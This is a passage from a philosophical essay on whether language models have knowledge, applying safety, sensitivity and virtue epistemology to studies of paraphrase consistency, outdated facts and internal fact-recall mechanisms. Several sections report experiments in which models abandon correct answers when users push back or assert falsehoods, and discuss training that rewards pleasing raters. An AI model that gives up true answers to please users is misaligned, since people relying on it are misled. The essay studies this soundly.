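Many people without training in philosophy say that Henry does know he is looking at a barn, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some epistemologists do not count the example as a genuine Gettier case. Henry's eyesight is good and he is looking at a real barn, so it is not obvious why fakes he never looked at should matter.

If Henry does know, the tourist who happened to pick the one good travel app may also know where the garden is. But the same reasoning does not apply to the X-ray models, because Henry's belief depends on the barn, while their diagnoses depended largely on things other than the disease. It does not apply to the violin answer either, because the model's argument was about the wrong quantity.

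Norton (2026) replies differently in *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress*, arguing that lucky discoveries are common in science and no cause for alarm. In 1729, for example, James Bradley explained why the earth's motion slightly shifts the apparent positions of stars. A star at right angles to the earth's motion shifts by an angle of about v/c, where v is the earth's speed and c is the speed of light. Bradley calculated this by adding velocities as Newton did, a method that special relativity later showed to be wrong for light. His result is still approximately correct because the relativistic correction is of the order of (v/c)², and the earth moves at only about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light.

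Norton calls this kind of luck an "unanticipated saving factor" and finds it in six other famous discoveries. John Dalton founded modern atomic theory with rules that led him to conclude, wrongly, that water has one hydrogen atom per oxygen atom. Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of heat engines while believing that heat is a substance that engines do not use up. Norton thinks it doesn't matter whether these scientists had knowledge by a philosopher's definition, because they found something true and later scientists could give it a better foundation.

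This is a good reason to value lucky answers, but it does not show that they are knowledge. That reason also depends on someone checking the result later. A physicist can confirm the model's count of values below 14 by calculating them, but a patient given a wrong diagnosis may begin the wrong treatment before anyone has checked it.

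## Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock would have been wrong a minute later. Many philosophers have tried to turn this observation into a condition on knowledge. The best-known attempt is the safety condition, which requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of its three main defenders, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard.

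### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers explain what could easily have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. Let B(p) mean that a person believes p by a particular method, and let A □→ C mean that if A were the case, C would be the case. Sosa's condition is

B(p) □→ p.

A belief that p is safe if p is true in every close world in which the person believes p by the same method. Pritchard is more lenient, allowing the belief to be false in a few close worlds, though in none of the very closest. Williamson allows no errors in close cases, and he counts believing a similar falsehood on a similar basis as an error, so on his view someone who knows p could not easily have done so.

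Robert Nozick had earlier proposed a different condition, sensitivity:

¬p □→ ¬B(p).

One proposed condition for knowing p is that if p were false, the person would not believe it by the same method. Another is that if the person believed p by that method, p would be true. The two look equivalent, because "if A, then C" normally amounts to "if not C, then not A". That rule fails for claims about what would have happened. In an example from David Lewis, Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away to avoid her. Olga would still have gone if Boris had gone, but it is false that Boris would still have stayed away if Olga had stayed away.

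A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Most people believe that they are not brains in vats, fed false experiences. If no world where they are is close to the actual one, the belief is safe. But it is not sensitive, because a brain in a vat would hold it too.

A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. Mary's unreliable thermometer happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C, and she believes it. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her before she forms any belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in another close world the thermometer gives a wrong reading and she believes it, so her belief is not safe.

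### Truths that could not have been false

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and ends up believing the first, which is correct. This person does not know that the equation is true, but the belief meets Sosa's condition because the equation is true in every possible world. Nozick accepted that sensitivity cannot be applied to such truths, since they are not false in any world.

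Pritchard and Williamson solve the problem by holding the method fixed and looking at what other beliefs it could have produced. The coin could easily have led to the false belief about division, so the belief it did produce is not safe.

Stable facts about the world raise the same difficulty. The Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama in every close world, so even a model that guesses "Okayama" meets Sosa's condition. If the model answers "Tokyo" when a user rewords the question, that is a different belief, and the belief that the garden is in Okayama still meets the condition. Experiments with rewording therefore bear on safety only if safety also depends on the other outputs of the same method, as it does for Pritchard and Williamson.

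The method must also be broad enough to include those other outputs. If each wording of a question counted as a separate method, a wrong answer to one wording would never matter for an answer to another. Williamson acknowledges that safety faces the generality problem just as reliabilism does.

### Close cases for a language model

At least five things could easily have been different when a model answers a question.

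| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| The random sample | The program draws another answer to the same prompt |
| The wording | A user asks the same question in French |
| The conversation | The user replies "Are you sure?" |
| The training run | Developers train on the same pages in a different order |
| The world | A government renames its capital |

Researchers can easily test the first three. Testing the effect of training means training the model again, which is expensive for a large model.

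The number of words or pixels that change is a poor guide to how close a case is to the actual one. Vandenburgh points out that if a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, much of an X-ray image would be different, but little else about the world would. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, so that two very different situations produced the same image. With text, translating a question into French changes nearly every word but not the right answer, while adding the word "Koishikawa" before "Korakuen" changes the right answer to Tokyo.

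Vandenburgh also argues that safety does not require a model to withstand every deliberate attack. Someone could disguise mules as zebras and fool visitors to a zoo, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras. Safety depends on how likely an attack is where people use the model. Users often question correct answers, so pushback is usually a closer possibility than an input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

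### An example with rewordings and samples

Suppose a researcher asks a model where the Koraku-en Garden is and what Kazakhstan's capital is now called. The researcher words each question in five ways and samples 20 answers to each wording. The counts are invented.

| Wording | "Okayama" | "Nur-Sultan" |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 20 | 20 |
| Long, polite question | 20 | 20 |
| Question in French | 18 | 20 |
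| Sentence to complete | 19 | 20 |
| Question with a spelling mistake | 4 | 20 |
| Total out of 100 | 81 | 100 |

The model's answer about the garden looks safe if only repeated samples of the short question count as close. If all five wordings count, 19 of the 100 close cases are errors, so Williamson's condition fails. Under Pritchard's version, the result depends on whether any of those errors are among the very closest cases.

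Even the perfect score on the short question is limited evidence. A model that got this question wrong 5% of the time would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of answering it correctly 20 times in a row.

The answer about Kazakhstan never varies, but it has been wrong since 2022, so its stability does not make it safe. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this kind of mistake a self-consistent error, defined as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same under greedy decoding and in 15 random samples.

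Varying the prompt shows whether an answer stays the same, but safety also depends on how the answer relates to the facts. A stable, true answer can still be unsafe. For example, a model trained in 2018 that names Astana as Kazakhstan's capital is right today only because the city, renamed Nur-Sultan in 2019, got its old name back in 2022.

### Experiments with rewording

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased factual queries, to show that the language models of the time often answered paraphrases of the same query inconsistently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 later models, including GPT-4.1, on factual questions and mathematical problems. They had one of these models, GPT-4.1-mini, write the paraphrases, then removed any that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning. The models answered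 without random sampling, so any differences came from the wording.

Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all wordings, it got 38.4% right. Its original result differed from its most common one on 14% of questions, but the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. On 30% of questions, its result varied between wordings.

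Some of these differences do not matter for safety. Faghih and colleagues counted declining to answer as a separate result, and a model that declines has not formed a false belief. Qwen-3 1.7B, a very small model, got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, but its results varied on 47% of the questions. Most of that variation was probably between wrong answers and refusals.

The mathematical problems give clearer evidence. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the original versions of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Its results varied between wordings on 15% of the problems, so it must have got at least one wording of each of these wrong.

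Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one wording as a sign of latent knowledge. This test is lenient, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to guess correctly. Being right under every wording is closer to safety. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that used a long chain of thought were more consistent, so the leading models of late 2026 are probably more consistent than the ones in this study.

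### Experiments with pushback

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%.

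If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy, so it gained 5.7 percentage points with the longer replies. Accuracy rises only if the starting accuracy a is below c/(c + k), which is about 76% here. A model with the same c and k that started above that level would get worse.

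Pushback did more harm in some other experiments. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to short factual questions and repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected only two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. But users could also get it to abandon right answers by suggesting plausible wrong ones. The difference from Lee's results may be due to the questions, since more reasoning can fix a mistake in working but cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

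Larger models also change their answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and false claims from the user changed 15% to 34%. Equally accurate models can differ greatly in how stable their answers are. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of a set of factual questions correctly before a group discussion. After three other participants argued for a false answer, HY3 ended up with that answer on 25% of the questions it had got right, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%.

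No single number can describe how a model responds to pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven leading models. Some replies only challenged the model's answer, while others asserted the opposite. A model's ranking on one type of reply barely predicted its ranking on the other.

It is also unclear whether an answer that a model abandons under pressure was unsafe to begin with. Misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. A student who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may stop believing it if a trusted teacher insists on Sydney. Similarly, a model that accepts a user's false claim is relying on the user's word, which is arguably a different method from the one behind its first answer. But "Are you sure?" provides almost no evidence about where a garden is. If that question alone makes a model switch from Okayama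 to Tokyo, its first answer probably could easily have been wrong.

### Facts that change after training

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its answers from memory cannot reflect later events. This makes many of its beliefs insensitive, meaning that the model would still hold them if they were false. Suppose a model correctly names a country's prime minister. It would probably have learned another name if this person had lost an election before the training data ended, but it would still give the same name if they had resigned yesterday.

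Sensitivity depends on the closest way for the answer to be false. A resignation yesterday usually requires a smaller change to history than a different election result years ago, so the model's belief about who is prime minister is probably not sensitive. It may still be safe if the prime minister's position is secure, but during a leadership crisis it is neither safe nor sensitive.

When a fact changes, researchers can observe the failure directly. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts with recorded histories. The models sometimes gave outdated answers confidently, but even then a simple classifier could find a signal in their internal activity of whether the fact had changed since training. The weights cannot contain information about later events, so the signal presumably reflects which kinds of fact tend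 to change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) applies the same idea to law, with questions that a model will get wrong if it relies on a version of a statute from before its training ended.

A model can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. "The capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan in 2021" remains true even if the government later changes the name. If the capital had been called something else that year, a model trained on news from that time would probably have learned the other name.

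### Hornischer's theorem

A developer might want every answer that a model gives to survive small changes to the input. The philosopher Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proved that this aim conflicts with other reasonable ones. Let φ be a behaviour, such as answering "Okayama", and let □φ mean that the model shows it robustly, which in the simplest case means on all sufficiently similar inputs. Hornischer considers four principles:

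- **Factivity:** if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour (□φ → φ).
- **Robustness:** if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly (φ → □φ).
- **Countermodels:** if there is an input on which a model does not show a trustworthy behaviour, there is also one on which it robustly does not show it.
- **Moore-closure:** if φ is trustworthy, so is "φ, or robustly not φ". This means that the model cannot easily be tricked into φ.

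Together they imply that trustworthy behaviour is trivial, because a model that shows it on any input similar to a given one must show it on all of them. They therefore rule out any boundary between inputs where the model answers "Okayama" and similar inputs where it does not.

The proof is easiest to see for uniform robustness, where two inputs count as similar if they are less than a fixed distance ε apart. Suppose that answering "Okayama" is trustworthy, and that the model gives that answer on input s₁ but not on input sₙ. Suppose also that the two are connected by a chain of inputs s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each less than ε from the next. Because the model answers "Okayama" on s₁, Robustness requires the same answer on s₂, then on s₃, and so on up to sₙ, which contradicts the assumption about sₙ. The proof resembles Williamson's argument about small differences between mental states.

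If small edits can turn a question about Koraku-en into one about the Koishikawa Korakuen, the right answer changes from Okayama to Tokyo, so a useful model has to change its answer somewhere along the way.

One way out is to let the required distance vary from input to input. Hornischer thinks this is too weak, because the distance can then be so tiny that any typical neural network classifier counts as robust. A more promising option uses probability. A behaviour is robust on input s if

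Pₛ(φ) > τ,

where Pₛ gives more weight to inputs similar to s, and τ is a threshold.

Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, and the model answers "Okayama" on a but not on b. Let Pₐ give a probability of 3/4 to a and 1/4 to b, and let P_b give 1/2 to each. If τ is 2/3, the answer is robust on a. On b, neither giving the answer nor withholding it is robust, since each has a probability of 1/2. The behaviour is not trivial, but the model does not robustly withhold the answer on any input, so Countermodels fails. Hornischer proves that if τ is at least 1/2, the four principles still imply triviality even with a weaker form of Factivity, so non-trivial behaviour must violate at least one of the four.

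Hornischer compares Robustness to the safety condition, but the theorem does not show that safe beliefs are impossible, because safety applies only to cases of knowledge. Robustness applies to every case in which a model shows a trustworthy behaviour. A model can know where Koraku-en is when the question is clear, and still answer correctly without knowing when the question is almost ambiguous between the two gardens.

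### Objections to safety

Pritchard argues that people cannot know from the odds alone that their lottery ticket will lose, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. A world in which the ticket wins is therefore very close, however improbable it is. Similarly, a model that samples its answers could have given a wrong one if only the random draw had been different. By the same reasoning, such a model would know nothing, even if it made one mistake in a million, while the same weights might have knowledge under greedy decoding.

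A defender of safety can reply that a rare wrong token is more like a slip of the tongue than a false belief. People who know that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia occasionally say the wrong name. This reply works only if a model's beliefs are distinct from the words it produces.

Williamson holds that nobody can decide which cases are similar enough to matter without already relying on judgements about knowledge. He accepts this because he does not aim to define knowledge in other terms. But this means his condition cannot settle a dispute about whether a model knows something, because people who disagree about that may also disagree about which rewordings count as close.

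In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) rejects the condition altogether. He imagines looking at his watch on his wedding day and realising that it is ten to nine and he will be late. He wants to know what time it is, but he does not want his belief to be true, let alone true in close worlds. Piller concludes that when people want to find things out, they want to be safe from error themselves, by being able to tell different situations apart, rather than to have safe beliefs.

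The argument seems to prove too much, because Piller does not want his belief about the time to be true either, yet truth is plainly necessary for knowledge. He replies that wanting to know means wanting to believe whatever is the case. But a defender of safety can similarly say that people want a safe belief about the time, whatever the time is.

Piller's distinction is still useful for testing models. A model that answered "Okayama" to every question about a Japanese garden would be right about Koraku-en however the question was worded. Asking it about the Koishikawa Korakuen would show that it could not tell the two gardens apart.

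Safety may also not be enough for knowledge. In one example, Jones strikes a dry match and believes it will light because others of the same brand always have. It does light, but only because of a rare burst of radiation. In every other close world, friction lights it. Jones's belief is true in all these worlds, yet it seems true by luck, because what actually lit the match had nothing to do with his reasons. Sosa, who once defended safety, later moved to a theory that requires a belief to be apt, meaning correct because of the believer's competence.

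## Whether correct answers are to the model's credit

Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. He calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit, but not apt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* explains how this applies to beliefs. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from an intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief. Theories like this one, which explain knowledge by the knower's abilities or character, are called virtue epistemology.

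Jones's belief that his match will light is not apt, because it is true thanks to a burst of radiation rather than his skill at judging matches. But an apt belief doesn't have to be safe. An archer still deserves credit for a good shot even if a gust of wind could easily have blown the arrow off course. Sosa therefore accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, but only in a basic sense, which Sosa calls animal knowledge.

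Only something with an aim can succeed or fail. In *The Virtue Epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa explains that an aim can be functional without being intentional. Our eyes aim to represent our surroundings accurately, though nobody decides this. So a model without intentions could have apt beliefs, provided getting things right is part of its function.

### Competence and motive

Sosa defines a competence as a disposition, based in the agent, that makes success very likely in normal conditions. He divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. An archer needs training, but she must also be sober and have enough light. In a language model, the weights supply the skill, a very high sampling temperature puts the model in bad shape, and a garbled prompt is a bad situation. Some wrong answers can therefore be blamed on shape or situation rather than skill, but not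 all. Users often make spelling mistakes, so a model that fails whenever they do is failing in normal conditions.

John Greco similarly holds that people know something if their reliable faculties are the most salient part of the explanation of why they are right. Neither theory requires the knower to care about truth, so a language model could satisfy both. John Turri does not require reliability either. He argues that other achievements do not depend on it, since a basketball player who misses most of her long shots still deserves credit for the ones she makes through skill. In his studies, about 80% of people said that a character knew something, whether the character was usually right or usually wrong. If Turri is correct, a model that does badly on obscure facts may still know the ones it recalls.

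For Linda Zagzebski, virtues are character traits, such as open-mindedness, that include a motive to reach the truth. Fierro and colleagues keep this motive in their definition of virtue for models, and they suggest checking whether a model can tell reliable training data from unreliable data. A model that passed would have an ability that truth-seekers need, but it might lack their motive, just as a librarian can sort good sources from bad ones without caring about their content.

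One could require the motive of people but not of machines. Opinion is divided on whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, 33% of philosophers wanted different definitions and 30% wanted the same one. Among computer scientists, 44% wanted different definitions and 34% wanted the same one.

### Recalling a fact or guessing it

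A high score does not show that a particular answer is apt, because the model may have guessed that one. For example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have retained her birthplace, or it may give that answer for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name.

Researchers can look for the difference inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and another, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information held at each token. In 2023 Geva and colleagues described how these parts work together to complete a fact:

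- MLPs add information about Lindgren to the last token of her name;
- attention carries the relation, "was born in", to the end of the prompt;
- attention in later layers then extracts the matching information from her name.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which an MLP combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of the person, and connections from that representation bring in facts about him.

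Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers and assumed that the model had recalled them. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They examined 1,209 correct completions used in an earlier study and found that 510 probably relied on shortcuts such as the form of a name. In another check, they found 365 about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

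They then collected separate examples of each kind of answer and blocked the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The results below are for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

| Kind of answer | How the researchers identified it | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct, stable across paraphrases, about a well-known subject, with no sign of a shortcut | About 80% |
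| Guess | Of the right type, such as a city, but not stable across paraphrases | About 40% |
| Shortcut | Stable, but about an invented person | Little or none |
| Ordinary text | Not a fact at all | About 7% |

A small classifier given only internal measurements from the models identified the kind of answer correctly 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Recall therefore differs detectably from guessing inside the models, but not clearly enough to classify every answer correctly. Saynova and colleagues also admit that their filters missed some shortcuts.

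The traces differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that two models could reach the same fact by several routes. This makes it harder to find what made an answer correct, because blocking one route may not change the answer even if the model normally uses that route. But having several routes doesn't count against a model's competence, since a person who can remember a date in two ways is, if anything, better at remembering it.

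A shortcut can be a competence in Sosa's sense if it is right often enough. But this one would be a competence at guessing origins from names, and a model that used it would give the same answer for an Astrid Lindgren from Minnesota.

### How models do sums

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because a model can get a sum right without having seen it before. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. They found that the models combine many simple rules, each carried out by individual units of the network called neurons, rather than using the method taught in school or recalling memorised answers. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more probable. Others respond to different patterns, such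 as an even first number. Each makes the right answer, 158, slightly more probable, and together they usually make it the most probable.

To check whether the rules caused the correct answers, the researchers switched off neurons whose rules applied to a given sum. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. A lucky guess would not depend on those particular neurons. When the models got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons were usually present but promoted the right answer less strongly, which looks more like imperfect skill than no skill.

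*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A review of the paper compares part of its findings to a multiplication table learned by heart. One internal feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It would help with both 36 + 59 and 416 + 29, so it is more general than a memory of either sum. A model that only estimated the size of the sum would have to guess the last digit.

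Other work helps to explain how a network can find that digit. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises studies in which models represent numbers as points on waves or on a helix, which works rather like a clock. On a dial with ten hours, the number n sits at an angle of

360° × n/10,

so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. Waves with longer periods give the approximate size of the answer. In long additions, noise can push a carried digit over a boundary, so the answer comes out wrong by one.

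*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, for February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this gives us reason to trust the model on new cases, as long as the circuit still controls the output. Such a circuit is close to what Sosa means by a competence.

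A collection of small rules can also be a competence. Sosa's definition requires success in normal conditions, not an elegant method, and some philosophers defend human rules of thumb on the same grounds. But researchers have studied these mechanisms only for certain tasks and in a few models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* warns that other models may work differently.

### The traveller in Chicago

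Most of the facts a model gets right were first written down by people. Jennifer Lackey argues that learning from others is a problem for any theory on which knowers deserve credit for what they know. In her example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Morris now seems to know where the tower is, but he is right because the passer-by knows the city, not because of any ability of his own.

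Morris does deserve a little credit. He would not have asked a toddler, or believed someone who placed the tower in France. But if that is enough, credit is too cheap. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, compares him with Fiona, who is in Henry's position among the fake barns. Her eyesight does far more to explain why she is right than Morris's choice of passer-by does, yet most people who defend credit theories deny that she knows. They therefore face a dilemma:

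- if credit is demanding enough to exclude people in Gettier cases, it also excludes Morris, so knowledge does not require it;
- if credit is easy enough to include Morris, it also includes people in Gettier cases, so it does not explain what they lack.

Wayne Riggs replies that Morris may not know where the tower is, since accepting whatever a random stranger says is a bad way to form beliefs. Lackey answers that this standard would rule out much ordinary knowledge. Few people could tell if the passenger next to them on a plane gave a false name, and three-year-olds cannot tell good teachers from bad ones.

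Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, as a football player does for catching a touchdown pass. To earn partial credit, a person must help make a belief correct, not just help bring it about. Sosa imagines an expert guiding a beginner's hands on a bow. If the beginner decides only when to let go, he causes the shot, but it hits the target because of the expert.

Lackey objects that partial credit is not enough for knowledge. In one example, Isabella works for days on a long proof. Without her noticing, her roommate deletes a negation sign from one step and later adds one to another step. The changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She deserves much of the credit, but she does not know that the conclusion is true. A model would be in a similar position if it made two sign errors in its chain of thought that happened to cancel out.

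Sosa could answer that Isabella's belief is not apt, just as a shot is not apt when one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. That is plausible, but it means we have to judge whether a contribution led to success in the right way, not only whether there was one. Lackey's dilemma is hard to escape without an account of what the right way is.

### Dividing the credit for a model's answer

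In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs distinguishes whether someone deserves praise for a true belief from whether the belief is attributable to them. Only the second matters here, so a model would not have to deserve praise to know something.

When a model correctly answers that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, the people who wrote about the garden deserve most of the credit, because the model would have answered "Tokyo" if they had all written that. But the model deserves some credit too, because it has to distinguish this garden from the Koishikawa Korakuen and answer a question that no page worded in quite the same way. A worse model trained on the same pages might confuse the two gardens. The model deserves a larger share of the credit when it correctly answers that 226 − 68 = 158. People wrote the examples of subtraction it learned from, but its own rules can produce the answer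 even if none of those examples included this problem.

Developers choose the text, design the network and run the training, so they mostly contribute to the model's competence rather than to individual answers. A coach deserves credit for making someone a good archer, but the archer still deserves credit for her shots. If a developer corrects a particular answer and the model merely repeats the correction, the case is closer to an expert guiding a beginner's hands.

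In *Virtue epistemology*, Greco (2021) describes some knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of speaker and hearer. This description fits Morris and the passer-by, who cooperate, better than it fits a model and its sources, because most authors wrote for human readers, many of them before language models existed.

Unlike Morris, a model in the first stage of training cannot choose its sources. Morris could have ignored a passer-by who was obviously drunk, but the training algorithm makes the next word more probable whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a hoax. Riggs's complaint about trusting strangers therefore applies better to this stage than to Morris. But young children are also poor at choosing their sources and still know many things, so a model's inability to choose does not by itself show that it knows nothing.

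All this assumes that a model can earn credit. If it is only a tool, its share of the credit belongs to the people who made and use it.

### Training that rewards pleasing answers

Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT aims at truth, but its training rewarded matching text and pleasing raters, neither of which always requires accuracy. If a system's function depends on what its training rewarded, accuracy is at most one of ChatGPT's several functions.

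An archer who always shoots where the crowd is looking will hit the bullseye when the crowd looks at it. The shot takes skill, but it hits the bullseye only because the crowd was looking there. If a model answers "Okayama" because the user seems to expect it, the answer likewise shows skill at pleasing people rather than at locating gardens. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of Anthropic's research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude first settles on the result and then looks for steps that lead to it. If such a result came from a user's hint and happened to be right, the user would deserve the credit.

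Rewarding approval does not always have this effect. A student who learns history to please her parents still learns history. If raters check the facts and prefer true answers, their approval can strengthen a model's ability to recall them. The danger is in the questions that raters get wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, they prefer the true answer on 950 and a popular mistake on the other 50. A model that learned to give whatever they prefer would be right 95% of the time, but its correct answers would be due to the raters being well informed.

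A researcher can test for this by changing what the user seems to want while keeping the facts the same. If the user hopes that the garden is in Tokyo and the model still answers "Okayama", the answer probably depends on what the model has retained about the garden. In experiments where users push back, models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers. A model that changes its answer may still have the right information and fail to state it, in which case the reward has affected its honesty more than its competence.

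For Sosa and Greco, rewarding pleasing answers matters only where it affects why the model is right. It is a more general problem for Fierro and colleagues' definition, which allows no motive except truthfulness. That is stricter than what we ask of people, since a doctor can know a diagnosis while also wanting to please the patient. A fairer requirement would be that the motive for truth outweighs the motive to please when they conflict. A model that kept to the truth against a user's wishes would behave as this requires, but it might have no motives at all.

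## Whether prediction from statistics can give knowledge

Critics object that a language model only outputs what is probable given its training text, and that this can't amount to knowledge. A claim can be extremely probable and true without anyone knowing that it is true.

### The lottery and the Blue Bus

If you hold one of a million tickets in a lottery with one winner, and the draw has happened but you haven't heard the result, the probability that your ticket lost is 0.999999. You know that it very probably lost, but most people would deny that you know it lost, even if it did.

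It is tempting to reply that a chance of one in a million is still too much doubt. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, answer this with a second case. This time your ticket had a one in a thousand chance of winning. You read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and yours are not there. If the newspaper gets the numbers wrong about one time in a thousand, the chance that you won after all is roughly

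0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

which is the same as before. But now nearly everyone would say that you know you lost. Since the probabilities are equal, something else must explain the difference.

Lawyers discuss a similar pair of cases. In the first, a bus causes harm, and an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's evidence but are generally unwilling to hold the company liable on the basis of market share alone.

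A witness who is wrong 30% of the time probably doesn't give the court knowledge either, so the lottery is the better test of what knowledge requires. But people are still reluctant to rely on statistics when the odds are higher. If only ten of the 1,000 people in a stadium bought tickets, there is a 99% chance that John, who was there, got in without paying. It would still seem wrong to convict him on that basis.

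### Why the odds are not enough

The philosopher Judith Thomson looked for the difference in what causes the evidence. When a witness sees a blue bus, the bus causes her report. But the bus in the accident did not cause the company's market share, and a lottery draw does not cause the odds. Enoch and colleagues point out that Thomson's discussion relied on a causal theory of knowledge, which few philosophers now accept. One difficulty for such theories is that people know many mathematical truths, which do not seem to cause anything. That is less of a problem for facts about a bus or a city.

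Enoch and colleagues prefer to explain the cases by sensitivity: a belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed its numbers, and you would not have believed that you lost. If you had only the odds to go on, you would have believed it anyway. Similarly, the Blue Bus Company would still run 70% of the buses if another company's bus had caused the harm. Enoch and colleagues think that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one if all else is equal, but they do not insist that knowledge always requires sensitivity. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argued that safety is what matters in court, and Enoch and Spectre defended their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

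Martin Smith proposes a third explanation, which he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would require special explanation. If the witness says the bus was blue but it was red, we want to know what went wrong. Perhaps the light was poor, or she was lying. If we relied on market share and the bus was red, nothing more needs explaining, because we expected to be wrong 30% of the time. Enoch and colleagues agree that this fits the cases, but they find it mysterious why one mistake requires explanation and the other doesn't.

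People may still reasonably prefer accuracy to knowledge. Enoch and colleagues would rather have their children live under a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people than under one that convicts only on evidence of the right kind. They distrust statistical evidence in court mainly because of incentives. If a court would convict John whether or not he bought a ticket, the law gives him no reason to buy one. Someone choosing a language model may likewise want the most accurate one, even if some of its correct answers are not knowledge.

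### Probable text and probable facts

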